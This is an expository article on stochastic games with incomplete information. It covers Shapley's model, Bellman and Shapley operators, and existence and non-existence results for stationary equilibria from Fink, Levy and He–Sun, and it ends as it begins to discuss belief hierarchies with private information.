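# Stochastic games with incomplete information: when stationary equilibria exist and how players can learn approximate ones

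## What is a stochastic game, and what can its players fail to know?

In a stochastic game, the same players play round after round while the situation around them changes, partly by chance and partly because of what they do. Economists use such games to model firms whose prices today affect tomorrow's market, and engineers use them for devices that share a network. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game.

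A stochastic game has a set of players, a set $S$ of states, and a set of actions for each player. In each round, all players see the current state $s$ and act simultaneously. If $a$ lists their actions, player $i$ receives the payoff $r_i(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $P$ is called the transition kernel. An action can therefore affect both the current payoffs and the next state. In reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error, researchers call this model a Markov game and call a strategy a policy.

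*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* studies a very small case, in which two players face one of two prisoner's dilemmas each round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and gives the other a benefit, which is larger in a "rich" state than in a "poor" one. In one version, the next round is in the rich state exactly when both players have just cooperated. If the benefit in the rich state is 3, two cooperators there earn 2 each per round, while a lone defector earns 3 for one round and the game then moves to the poor state.

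Whether that defection pays depends on how a player adds up payoffs over time. The discounted payoff is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where a small $\gamma$ means an impatient player. Shapley's own game had a positive chance of stopping after every round, which comes to much the same thing: a game that continues with probability $\gamma$ each time has the same expected total as one that discounts by $\gamma$. Some authors multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of a single round.

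The average payoff is the long-run mean per round, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(s_t,a_t)$ as $T$ grows, and it weights the far future and the present equally. It is harder to define because the mean may not converge. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* gives a one-player example. A coin toss picks one of two plans, and each plan alternates between stretches of earning 1 and stretches of earning 0, with every stretch far longer than all the earlier ones combined. One plan earns 1 whenever the other earns 0, so the expected payoff in each round is 1/2. But in any run the mean keeps falling back towards 0. The lower limit of the expected mean is therefore 1/2, while the expectation of the lower limit is 0, so a theorem about average payoffs has to specify which definition it uses.

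A strategy says how a player acts, possibly at random, after anything the player may have observed. Write $\sigma$ for the strategies of all players and $\sigma_{-i}$ for those of everyone but $i$. The profile $\sigma$ is an ε-equilibrium if

$$V_i(s,\sigma)\;\ge\; V_i(s,\tau_i,\sigma_{-i})-\varepsilon$$

for every player $i$, every starting state $s$ and every alternative strategy $\tau_i$. Nobody can gain more than ε by deviating alone. With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium.

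Such general strategies are unwieldy because the number of possible histories grows without end. A stationary strategy needs only one probability distribution over actions for each state, which the player uses whenever that state comes up. In *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) distinguish stationary strategies from Markov strategies, which can depend on the date as well as the current state.

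The strategy "cooperate in the rich state, defect in the poor one" is stationary. If both players follow it from the rich state, each gets $2+2\gamma+2\gamma^2+\dots = 2/(1-\gamma)$. A player who deviates gets 3 and then nothing, because the other player defects in the poor state and neither can leave that state on their own. So the profile is a Nash equilibrium when $2/(1-\gamma)\ge 3$, that is, when $\gamma\ge 1/3$. At $\gamma=0.2$, following the strategy yields 2.5 and deviating yields 3, so the profile is only a 0.5-equilibrium. Defecting in both states is also a Nash equilibrium at every $\gamma$, so knowing that a stationary equilibrium exists is not enough to predict which one to expect.

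### One player who sees the state

With a single player the model becomes a Markov decision process. Let $V(s)$ be the most the player can earn from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a corridor with three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, after which there are no more rewards, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell, $V = 0.8\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 0.9\,V$, so $V = 0.8/0.82\approx 0.976$. From the left cell, $V = 0.8\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.976 + 0.18\,V$, so $V \approx 0.857$. Putting any two guesses for $V$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times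 its previous size. Repeating this step therefore leads to the same solution from any starting guess.

Suppose the player picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Neyman proves that no strategy does better, even one that depends on the past. Under any strategy, the expected payoff now plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V$ of the next state is at most $V$ of the current state, because $V$ is the maximum of this sum over actions. If we multiply the inequality for date $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and add over all dates, the $V$ terms cancel, so the expected total discounted payoff is at most $V$ of the starting state. Under the chosen rule every inequality is an equality, so a stationary strategy that never randomises is optimal. Neyman credits this result to David Blackwell, who also showed that, with finitely many states and actions, a single such strategy is optimal for every $\gamma$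 close enough to 1. That strategy is also optimal for the average payoff.

A player gains nothing from remembering past play if they see the current state and the other players respond only to it, because the state then holds everything about the past that affects future payoffs. The second condition holds when the other players use fixed stationary strategies, and Neyman notes that the player then faces a Markov decision process. Ozdaglar and colleagues can therefore define a stationary equilibrium by checking only stationary deviations, since no other deviation would do better.

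Finding an equilibrium is harder than solving a one-player problem, and Garrido-Merchán gives two reasons. The maximisation no longer splits up state by state, since a player's best action in one state depends on what rivals will do in the others. A player may also have to randomise, as in matching pennies, where any predictable choice loses. Even so, a fixed-point argument shows that a stationary equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions and payoffs are discounted.

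### Types and Bayes' rule

All of this assumes that the players know the game. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, asked what to do when they don't. One of his examples is a price war between two firms that don't know each other's costs. Firm 1's price depends on its guess about firm 2's costs, on its guess about firm 2's guess about firm 1's costs, and so on without end.

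Harsanyi ended the regress by modeling the firms' uncertainty as a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws each firm's costs, and how much each firm knows about the other, from a joint distribution that both firms know. Each firm sees only its own draw, which Harsanyi called its type. The rules of the game are then common knowledge again, and the only thing the players don't know is the outcome of a chance move. This assumes that everyone's beliefs come from one shared distribution. Harsanyi also treated players whose beliefs don't, but the shared distribution became the standard assumption.

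In an entry game from Garrido-Merchán, a newcomer's type is strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise, and only the newcomer knows its type. An established firm chooses whether to fight or accommodate. Fighting earns it −1 against a strong newcomer and 2 against a weak one, while accommodating earns it 1 either way. If the firm believes the newcomer is strong with probability $\mu$, its expected payoff from fighting is $2-3\mu$, so it fights only when $\mu<1/3$. At $\mu=0.6$ it accommodates, and then both types are better off entering.

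Bayes' rule says how the belief should move once the firm sees an entry:

$$\Pr(\text{strong}\mid\text{entry})=\frac{0.6\,e_S}{0.6\,e_S+0.4\,e_W},$$

where $e_S$ and $e_W$ are the probabilities with which strong and weak newcomers enter. If both types always enter, the answer is still 0.6 and the entry has taught the firm nothing. If weak newcomers entered only half the time, it would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The same observed act supports different beliefs, depending on the strategy that the observer attributes to the other player. In a one-shot game this matters little. In a repeated one, every action is evidence that rivals will use later, and players know it.

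### Four kinds of ignorance

In Shapley's model, a stationary strategy depends only on the current state, which every player sees. When information is incomplete, a definition of "stationary" must specify which variable the strategy depends on. If that variable could be the whole history of play, every strategy would be stationary. Useful definitions use a small variable that the player can compute, and the right variable depends on which players lack which information.

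Sometimes no player sees the state. For example, two fleets fishing the same waters may be unable to count the stock and have only a published survey that gives both the same rough indication. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) treats the two-player zero-sum version, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The players know the distribution of the initial state, and after each round they see both actions and a public signal, but not the new state or their payoff. The game is Shapley's if the signal always includes the new state, and the players are called "blind" if the signal is always the same. Because the players have the same evidence, they hold the same belief about the state, and that belief can replace the state. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that repeated games with this kind of symmetric ignorance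 reduce to stochastic games whose states are the players' beliefs. A stationary strategy then depends only on the shared belief. The drawback is that there is a continuum of possible beliefs even when there are only two possible states.

In other games one player sees the state and the other does not. For example, a trader knows what a share is worth this week, while a dealer sees only the trader's orders. In the classic model, due to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, chance picks the state once and it never changes. Jérôme Renault later let the state move. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) describes his version, in which the state follows a random process that neither player influences and both players see all actions. A trader who buys whenever the share is worth more than its price soon teaches the dealer to raise the price, so the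 trader has to weigh using the information against revealing it. It is natural for the dealer's strategy to depend on the dealer's belief about the share's value. The trader's strategy needs both that belief and the true value, and the trader can work out the belief because the actions are public. The fishing fleets' belief follows from the survey and the transition kernel, but the dealer's belief also depends on what strategy the dealer thinks the trader is using, as in the entry game.

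In other games, each player sees only its own part of the state. For example, each radio transmitter on a shared channel knows how many packets are waiting in its own queue but nothing about the other queues. Similarly, each firm in a market may know only its own costs. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), the state is a list $(s_1,\dots,s_n)$. Player $i$ knows its current $s_i$ and its own past states, actions and payoffs, but those payoffs may depend on every player's state and action.

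Here even a correct belief about the world may not be enough to choose an action. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two rescuers must each choose the left or the right door, with a victim behind one of them. Each gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They share a score of 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. In one version, they score −20 if they split up. Suppose that in this version a rescuer's signal points left. If the partner always goes left, going left is worth 6 on average. If the partner always goes right, going left is certain to score −20 and going right is worth −6 on average, so the rescuer should go against the signal. The rescuer's belief about the victim is the same in both cases, but the best choice also depends on the partner's behaviour, which in general depends on things only the partner has seen. For the transmitters, one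 candidate strategy is stationary in the player's own queue. If everyone can hear who transmits, another is stationary in the player's own queue plus a belief about the others' queues. An observer who tracks only the queues would see the second strategy as dependent on history.

Finally, players may all see the state without knowing all the payoffs or transition probabilities. Two shops on an online marketplace both see the sales ranking, but neither knows how its prices will move the ranking tomorrow or what a given rank is worth. Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish three cases. Players may know their own payoffs and the transition kernel and see the opponent's actions. They may know neither but still see the opponent's actions. Or they may know neither and not see the opponent's actions, in which case a player might not realise that there is an opponent. Players do not know the opponent's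 payoffs in any of these cases. The strategy the shops hope to reach can be stationary in the public ranking, as in Shapley's game, but their behaviour while learning it is not, because their estimates keep changing.

A player can face more than one of these kinds of ignorance at once. The transmitters in the independent-chains model, for example, have private states and also don't know their transition kernels. Whether something is treated as an unknown rule or an unseen state also depends on the modeller. Garrido-Merchán describes how Bayesian reinforcement learning puts a prior distribution on the unknown rules and treats them as a hidden part of the state, which applies Harsanyi's lottery to the environment. Under this approach, a shop needs a strategy that is stationary in both the ranking and its belief about how the marketplace works, and trying a new price has value because of what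 the shop can learn from it.

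## When does a stationary equilibrium exist if everyone sees the state?

Shapley proved in 1953 that a stationary equilibrium exists in every finite discounted game between two players with opposite interests, and a 1964 proof extended the result to any number of players. If the state can take a continuum of values, such as a price anywhere between 0 and 1, some games have no stationary equilibrium.

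### Two players with opposite interests

Suppose player 2 always loses what player 1 wins, and write $r(s,a,b)$ for player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses $a$ and player 2 chooses $b$. Suppose also that the players agree on a number $v(s')$ for what the rest of the game is worth to player 1 from each state $s'$. The current round is then an ordinary one-shot game that pays player 1

$$r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s').$$

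Every such game with finitely many actions has a value, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Player 1 can randomize over actions to guarantee at least this value on average, and player 2 can randomize to keep player 1's average payoff from exceeding it. Let $(Tv)(s)$ be the value in state $s$. The map $T$, called the Shapley operator, takes a guess $v$ of the states' values and returns another guess, $Tv$.

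In a hide-and-seek game with two rooms, a seeker and a hider each pick a room every round. If the rooms match, the seeker gets 1 and the game ends. Otherwise neither gets anything and they play again, with $\gamma=0.5$. If playing on is worth $v$ to the seeker, a match is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth $0.5v$. Both players do best to pick each room half the time, so $Tv=(1+0.5v)/2$. Starting from the guess 0, applying $T$ repeatedly gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and so on, approaching 2/3.

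This works in every finite zero-sum game because $T$ brings any two guesses closer together. If $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, the payoffs in the two one-shot games differ by at most $\gamma d$, since the transition probabilities add up to 1. A mix that secures $c$ in one of these games secures at least $c-\gamma d$ in the other, so the two values also differ by at most $\gamma d$. In symbols,

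$$\max_s|(Tv)(s)-(Tw)(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

So $T$ is a contraction, like the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and applying it repeatedly converges to its only fixed point $v^*$. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe this as backward induction from an imaginary last round. Starting from 0, the $k$-th step gives the value of a game with $k$ rounds left.

Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, proves that $v^*$ is the value of the infinite game by having player 1 use, in each state, an optimal mix from the one-shot game with $v=v^*$. The expected current payoff plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v^*$ of the next state is then at least $v^*$ of the current state, whatever player 2 does and however much player 2 remembers. Adding up these inequalities as in the one-player case shows that player 1 secures at least $v^*(s)$ from the starting state $s$. The same argument shows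 that player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $v^*(s)$. Both players therefore have stationary optimal strategies. If player 1's mix falls short of optimal by up to $\varepsilon$ in every one-shot game, player 1 loses at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole game.

### Any number of players

Shapley's operator relies on each one-shot game having a single value, which is not guaranteed when the players' interests are not opposite. Suppose two friends each choose between the opera and a football match. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the match, and nothing if they choose differently. This game has three Nash equilibria, with payoffs (2, 1), (1, 2) and, when both randomise, (2/3, 2/3). An iteration would have to pick one equilibrium in every state at every step, and it may then cycle instead of converging.

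Two papers avoided this problem by looking for a fixed point among strategies instead of payoffs. In *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, Fink (1964) considers games with finitely many states and actions and looks for a fixed point in the set $X$ of all profiles of stationary strategies. With two players, three states and two actions, a profile consists of six probabilities, one for each player in each state, so $X$ is a six-dimensional cube. In general, $X$ is a closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, where convex means that the average of any two profiles is also a profile.

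Fix a profile $\sigma$ in $X$. Each player $i$ then faces a Markov decision process whose Bellman equation has exactly one solution, $V_i^\sigma$. Let $\Phi(\sigma)$ be the set of best replies to $\sigma$, meaning all profiles in which every player, in every state, uses only actions that attain the maximum in that player's Bellman equation. If $\sigma$ belongs to $\Phi(\sigma)$, every player is replying optimally to the others, so $\sigma$ is a stationary equilibrium.

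Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a $\sigma$ if $X$ is closed, bounded and convex and $\Phi$ meets three conditions:

- $\Phi(\sigma)$ is never empty. With finitely many actions, some action always attains the maximum.
- $\Phi(\sigma)$ is convex. The average of two mixes over maximising actions is another mix over maximising actions.
- $\Phi$ has a closed graph: if $\sigma^n\to\sigma$ and $\tau^n\to\tau$, with each $\tau^n$ a best reply to $\sigma^n$, then $\tau$ is a best reply to $\sigma$. Fink proves this by showing that $V^\sigma$ changes continuously with $\sigma$.

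Convexity is not obvious, because a player's total payoff is neither concave nor even quasi-concave in that player's own stationary strategy (Baudin and Laraki, 2022, *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*). The average of two good strategies can therefore be worse than both. Fink avoids this problem because the Bellman equation separates the states. Once $V_i^\sigma$ is known, a strategy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions from a fixed list in each state, so averaging two optimal strategies gives another optimal strategy.

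Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, keeps the finite set of states but allows infinitely many actions, such as all prices in an interval, as long as the action sets are compact and payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. A mixed strategy is then a distribution over a continuum, so he needs the Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which extends Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. He applies it to a map on pairs, each consisting of a list of payoffs and a strategy profile. He bounds the payoffs by assuming, as Shapley did, that the game has a positive chance of stopping after every round. If that chance is at least $p$ and no single payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the expected total is at most $M/p$ in absolute value, as shown in the lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*.

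These theorems do not show how to find an equilibrium, but checking a candidate is a finite task. Baudin and Laraki derive from Fink's result that a stationary profile is an equilibrium if no player gains by switching to a stationary strategy that never randomises. With ten states and two actions in each, every player has $2^{10}=1024$ such strategies.

The proof uses the finite number of states to show that $X$ is closed and bounded in a space where two profiles are close if all their probabilities are close. Finiteness also makes payoffs continuous on that space, since an expected future payoff is a sum over finitely many next states.

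Both still hold when there are countably many states. Fink remarks that his proof carries over if payoffs are bounded. Sorin replaces all states after the first $n$ with a single absorbing state that pays 0, takes a stationary equilibrium of this smaller game, and passes to a limit as $n$ grows. This works because, from any given state, all but an arbitrarily small part of the probability falls on finitely many next states.

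### What goes wrong with a continuum of states

Many economic models have a state, such as wealth, capital or a stock of fish, that can take any value in an interval. A stationary strategy is then a function that assigns a mix of actions to each state. The function must be measurable, which roughly means regular enough for expected payoffs to be defined.

Now let the state be a number between 0 and 1, and let both friends go to the opera if the $n$-th binary digit of the state is 1 and to the match if it is 0. As $n$ grows, this strategy switches more and more often as the state varies, and no subsequence of these strategies converges at every state. The set of strategies is therefore no longer compact under Fink's notion of closeness.

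The digit strategies do converge under a weaker notion of convergence, which requires only that their averages over every interval of states converge. Their limit is "go to each with probability 1/2", but their payoffs do not converge to the payoff of that limit. The friends always meet under every digit strategy, but meet only half the time if they toss coins independently. The digits let the friends coordinate as a shared coin would, and averaging removes that coordination.

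The standard response is to search among payoffs again. Given a guess $v$ for what each state is worth to each player, let $N_v(s)$ be the set of all Nash equilibrium payoffs of the one-shot game in state $s$. If some $v$ satisfies $v(s)\in N_v(s)$ for every $s$, the corresponding equilibrium mixes form a stationary equilibrium. He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (their name for stationary equilibria), explain that the fixed-point theorem doesn't apply because the sets $N_v(s)$ are not convex. In the friends' game, for example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equilibrium payoffs but their midpoint (1.5, 1.5) is not. With finitely many states, the proof could avoid these sets by working with strategies. With a continuum of states, the lack of convexity also keeps the graph from being closed, because payoffs that switch ever faster between (2,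 1) and (1, 2) as the state varies converge on average to (1.5, 1.5), which lies outside the set.

Zero-sum games avoid the nonconvexity problem because $N_v(s)$ is then a single point. Shapley's contraction therefore extends to a continuum of states under mild conditions, and Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, lists this as a settled case.

For games with other payoffs, economists often add an assumption that Levy calls the absolute continuity condition. It requires a single probability distribution $\lambda$ on the states such that any set of states with probability 0 under $\lambda$ also has probability 0 in the next round, whatever the current state and actions. The next state then has a density $q(s'\mid s,a)$ relative to $\lambda$. A game in which the next state is an exact function of the current one usually violates the condition. Levy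 reports that earlier work had proved that stationary ε-equilibria exist under the condition for every ε > 0. It was still unknown whether an exact stationary equilibrium must exist, and one published proof that it does, even without the condition, had turned out to be flawed.

### Levy's deterministic example

Levy's first example has deterministic transitions. A state consists of the number $n$ of the player whose turn it is and an infinite sequence $y$ of +1s and −1s, except for a final state in which everyone gets 0 forever. Only player $n$'s choice, L or R, has any effect. If the game continues, the first entry drops off the sequence and the turn passes to the next player, returning to the first player after the last.

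| First entry of $y$ | Player $n$'s choice | Player $n$ gets | Previous player gets | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | L | 0 | $1/\gamma$ | goes on |
| +1 | R | 0.3 | 0 | ends |
| −1 | L | 0.7 | $1/\gamma$ | ends |
| −1 | R | 0 | 0 | goes on |

A payoff of $1/\gamma$ one round from now is worth 1 today, so going on is worth $p$ to player $n$, where $p$ is the probability that the next player chooses L. (Player $n$'s own next turn matters too, but Levy includes enough players to make it negligible. His bound requires 8 players at $\gamma=0.5$ and 58 at $\gamma=0.9$.) If the first entry is +1, player $n$ compares $p$ with 0.3 and so copies the next player when that player's choice is certain. If it is −1, player $n$ compares $p$ with 0.7 and does the opposite when the next player's choice is certain.

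Suppose a stationary equilibrium exists. Levy first shows that players almost never randomise. Draw each entry of $y$ by tossing a fair coin, and let $m$ be the probability of a state in which the player mixes L and R. Each state can be reached from two others, which differ only in their first entry. The player in one is indifferent only when $p$ is near $0.3$, and the player in the other only when $p$ is near $0.7$, so at most one of them mixes. The states that directly follow mixing states therefore have probability $2m$. These must also be mixing states, because a player mixes only if the next player does. So $2m\le m$, which means $m=0$.

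So in almost every state, the player chooses L or R with certainty, copying the next player after +1 and doing the opposite after −1. Flipping any single entry of $y$, however far along, reverses player $n$'s choice. The choice would have to depend on whether the number of −1s is even or odd, even though the sequence has infinitely many of them.

No measurable function can do this. Flipping the first entry exchanges the L states and the R states, so the L states have probability 1/2. But swapping two entries of $y$ changes either no entries or two, so the choice stays the same. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, any event about independent coin tosses that stays the same when finitely many tosses are reordered has probability 0 or 1, which contradicts the 1/2.

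The game does have an equilibrium with memory. The first player chooses L, and each later player copies the previous choice or makes the opposite one, depending on the entry that has just dropped off. Players can then choose L in a state after one history and R in the same state after another, which a stationary strategy doesn't allow.

Every comparison in the argument holds with some slack, so the argument also rules out stationary ε-equilibria for small ε, and it still works after small changes to the payoffs, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Even when strategies can depend on the date as well as the state, the game has no equilibrium that remains an equilibrium from every state and date onwards. Finite action sets, continuous payoffs and a compact set of states therefore don't guarantee that a stationary equilibrium exists.

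### The example with random transitions, and its correction

The deterministic example violates the absolute continuity condition, so Levy also built one that satisfies it. The state is a number $t$ between 0 and 1. Each round, the state either jumps to 1, where all payoffs are 0 forever, or moves to a uniformly random point between $t$ and 1. Two players, C and D, influence which move happens but not their own current payoffs, so each tries to continue when their expected future payoff is positive and to jump to 1 when it is negative.

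Levy added other players whose equilibrium behaviour was meant to offset expectations about the future. If C expected a positive future payoff, for example, C's current payoff would be negative, and vice versa. In a stationary equilibrium, C and D could then only get 0. But the construction was also supposed to give at least one of them a nonzero payoff in every round, and this contradiction would rule out a stationary equilibrium. To get both properties, Levy used a game with three actions per player, due to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, whose equilibria form a closed loop. Changes in what C and D do would move the other players around the loop.

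This example was wrong. Andrew McLennan found the error, and *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) describes it and presents a new example by Levy. The conclusion still holds that a game satisfying the absolute continuity condition can lack a stationary equilibrium. The error did not affect the deterministic example.

He and Sun describe the replacement. It has eight players with two or three actions each, and the state is again a number $s$ between 0 and 1. Four of the players choose 0 or 1. If $h$ of them choose 1, the game continues with probability $(1-s)h/64$, and the state moves to a uniformly random point between $s$ and 1. Otherwise the state jumps to 1 and stays there. The probability of continuing is therefore at most 1/16.

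Neither surviving example has an exact stationary equilibrium, and the deterministic one has no approximate stationary equilibrium either. The replacement example satisfies the absolute continuity condition, so it has a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, which is enough for an economist who can accept small errors.

### Restoring convexity

The most direct way to restore existence is to let everyone see a fresh random number, unrelated to the game, before each round. The friends can then go to the opera when the number is below 1/2 and to the match otherwise, which makes (1.5, 1.5) an equilibrium payoff. Any average of equilibrium payoffs can be reached this way, so $N_v(s)$ is replaced by its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, and the fixed-point theorem applies. Nowak and Raghavan (1992), in *Existence of Stationary Correlated Equilibria with Symmetric Information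 for Discounted Stochastic Games*, prove that a stationary equilibrium with such a public signal always exists if payoffs and transition densities are measurable in the state and continuous in the actions. One drawback is that players must coordinate on something irrelevant to the game. The theorem also needs the transition density, and Levy's deterministic example still has no stationary equilibrium when public signals are added.

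Often the model already contains something that can serve as the coin. Duggan (2012), in *Noisy Stochastic Games*, assumes that the state has two parts, $s=(h,r)$, where $r$ is noise with a continuous distribution that depends on the previous state and actions only through the new $h$. Every such game has a stationary equilibrium. The noise can affect payoffs, as a demand shock or a change in the weather does, and a public coin is the special case in which it affects nothing. In one of Duggan's applications, firms enter a market, leave it and invest, $h$ records which firms are present and their capital, and $r$ is a shock drawn afresh each period.

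He and Sun isolate what these two results have in common. Let $\mathcal S$ be the family of all events about the state, and let $\mathcal G$ be a smaller family of events, which amounts to a coarser description of the state. If $s=(h,r)$, for example, $\mathcal G$ could contain only the events about $h$. A game has a *coarser transition kernel* if, for some $\mathcal G$:

1. the density $q(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is $\mathcal G$-measurable for all $s$ and $a$, so that the coarse description of the next state is enough to work out its density;
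2. $\mathcal S$ has no $\mathcal G$-atom. A $\mathcal G$-atom is an event $D$ with $\lambda(D)>0$ inside which the coarse description already gives everything away: for every event $E\subseteq D$ there is a $G\in\mathcal G$ such that $E$ and $D\cap G$ differ only by an event of probability 0.

A stochastic game has a coarser transition kernel if, wherever the next state lands, that state includes some detail that its density does not depend on. He and Sun prove that every discounted stochastic game with such a kernel has a stationary equilibrium.

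The proof is short, and He and Sun (2013), in an earlier version of the paper, give it in about a page. Start with the convex hulls of the sets $N_v(s)$. The fixed-point theorem applies to them and yields a $v'$ for which $v'(s)$ is always an average of equilibrium payoffs. By a theorem of Evgeny Dynkin and Igor Evstigneev, if there are no $\mathcal G$-atoms, one can replace $v'$ by a function $v^*$ whose value $v^*(s)$ is a genuine equilibrium payoff in $N_{v'}(s)$ and whose average given the coarse description is the same, $\mathbb E(v^*\mid\mathcal G)=\mathbb E(v'\mid\mathcal G)$. In the friends' game, $v'$ would be (1.5, 1.5) everywhere, while $v^*$ would switch between (2, 1) and (1, 2) according to the detail $r$. For every current state and every choice of actions,

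$$\int v^*q\,d\lambda=\int \mathbb E(v^*\mid\mathcal G)\,q\,d\lambda=\int \mathbb E(v'\mid\mathcal G)\,q\,d\lambda=\int v'q\,d\lambda .$$

The first and last steps use the fact that $q$ depends only on the coarse description. Players therefore expect the same future payoffs under $v^*$ as under $v'$, so the one-shot games are the same, and $v^*(s)$ belongs to $N_{v^*}(s)$ in every state. This gives a stationary equilibrium that doesn't need a coin.

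The same argument works if the density is a finite sum

$$q(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}q_j(s',s,a)\,\rho_j(s'),$$

in which each $q_j$ needs only the coarse description of $s'$, while the densities $\rho_j$ may use every detail of $s'$ but do not depend on the current state and actions. He and Sun call this a *decomposable* coarser transition kernel. It is much less restrictive than it may seem. On the unit square, they construct a density that uses both coordinates of the next state fully and still splits in this way. A further theorem allows some individual states to have positive probability, as long as the condition holds on the rest.

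Several earlier results follow by choosing $\mathcal G$ suitably:

| Earlier assumption | What the coarse description $\mathcal G$ contains |
|---|---|
| A public random number (Nowak and Raghavan) | everything except the random number |
| Noise in the state (Duggan) | the part $h$ but not the noise $r$ |
| Finitely many actions, and transitions that depend only on the actions | nothing, with one $\rho_j$ for each combination of actions |
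| Transitions that mix finitely many fixed distributions, in weights set by the state and actions (Nowak, in 2003) | nothing, with one $\rho_j$ for each distribution |

The condition also covers games outside the earlier theorems, in which the distribution of the shock depends on past choices. He and Sun's example is a market with two firms that set prices in whole pennies. Only some of the firms can change their price in a given period, the cheaper firm takes the whole market, and the distribution of the next demand shock depends on the prices and on which firms could move. There are finitely many combinations of prices and firms able to move, so the density is a finite sum of the required form. One could instead make last period's prices and positions part of the state and apply Duggan's theorem, but the resulting strategies would depend on more than the original state, so they would not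 be stationary in the original game.

Levy and McLennan's example fails the condition. From state $s$, the continuous part of the transition is uniform between $s$ and 1, so its density is zero below $s$ and positive above. Knowing, for each $s$, whether the density is zero at the next state determines that state exactly. Any $\mathcal G$ rich enough to describe all these densities therefore contains every event, which leaves no spare detail to use for randomization.

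He and Sun call their condition minimal, but only for this method of proof. If there is a $\mathcal G$-atom, then for some sets of payoffs $v'$ cannot be replaced by $v^*$. The replacement can also fail when the finite sum becomes infinite. Games that violate the condition may still have stationary equilibria, as zero-sum games do.

Another line of work tries to avoid assuming convexity. *Corrigendum Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2023) requires only that the relevant sets of equilibrium payoffs be contractible, meaning that each can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. This excludes loops, which the known counterexamples under absolute continuity mainly rely on. A companion note, *Corrigendum A Fixed Point Theorem for Measurable Selection Valued Correspondences* (2023), shows by example that the approach depends on players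 having convex action sets, which a set of just two or three actions is not.

### Why this matters for beliefs

When the fishing fleets of the previous section use their shared belief as the state, their game has a continuum of states. Suppose the stock is either high or low and doesn't change, and the survey is right 80% of the time. From a belief of 0.5 that the stock is high, the next belief is 0.8 or 0.2. From 0.8 it is 0.94 or 0.5, and each belief leads to exactly two others. No single distribution $\lambda$ can give positive probability to every possible next belief, because there are uncountably many of them and a distribution can give positive probability to only countably many individual points. The absolute continuity condition therefore fails, so the theorems of Nowak and Raghavan, Duggan, and He and Sun don't apply. In this respect the belief game resembles Levy's deterministic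 example. If the survey instead reports a tonnage with a continuous error, the next belief can have a density, and the condition may hold.

If the fleets start from one known belief and there are finitely many actions and survey results, they can reach only countably many beliefs. The theorem for countably many states then gives an equilibrium that is stationary in the belief, but it does not give one measurable rule for all starting beliefs. Levy's deterministic game also has a stationary equilibrium on the states reachable from any single starting point, and his proof shows that no measurable strategy can combine these equilibria.

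## What takes the place of the state when players hold secrets?

The fishing fleets could use their belief about the stock as a state because both fleets held the same belief. Players with secrets hold different beliefs, and each has to guess the other's. Suppose two rescuers search a building, and each gets a private signal about the victim every round. A rescuer's best door depends on the partner's choice, which depends on the partner's signals, on the partner's beliefs about the first rescuer's signals, and so on. Harsanyi's lottery still gives each rescuer a well-defined belief, but a rescuer's type is now the whole list of signals so far. With two possible signals, two doors and publicly visible choices, a rescuer could face $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, histories in round ten.

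According to *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020), the regress of beliefs about beliefs stops at the first level where the beliefs are public or follow from lower-level beliefs by a public rule. If the players' secrets are independent, it stops at the first level. For example, if two neighbours have independent private costs, neighbour 1 can learn about neighbour 2's cost only from neighbour 2's public actions. Neighbour 2 knows those actions too, and so can work out what neighbour 1 believes.

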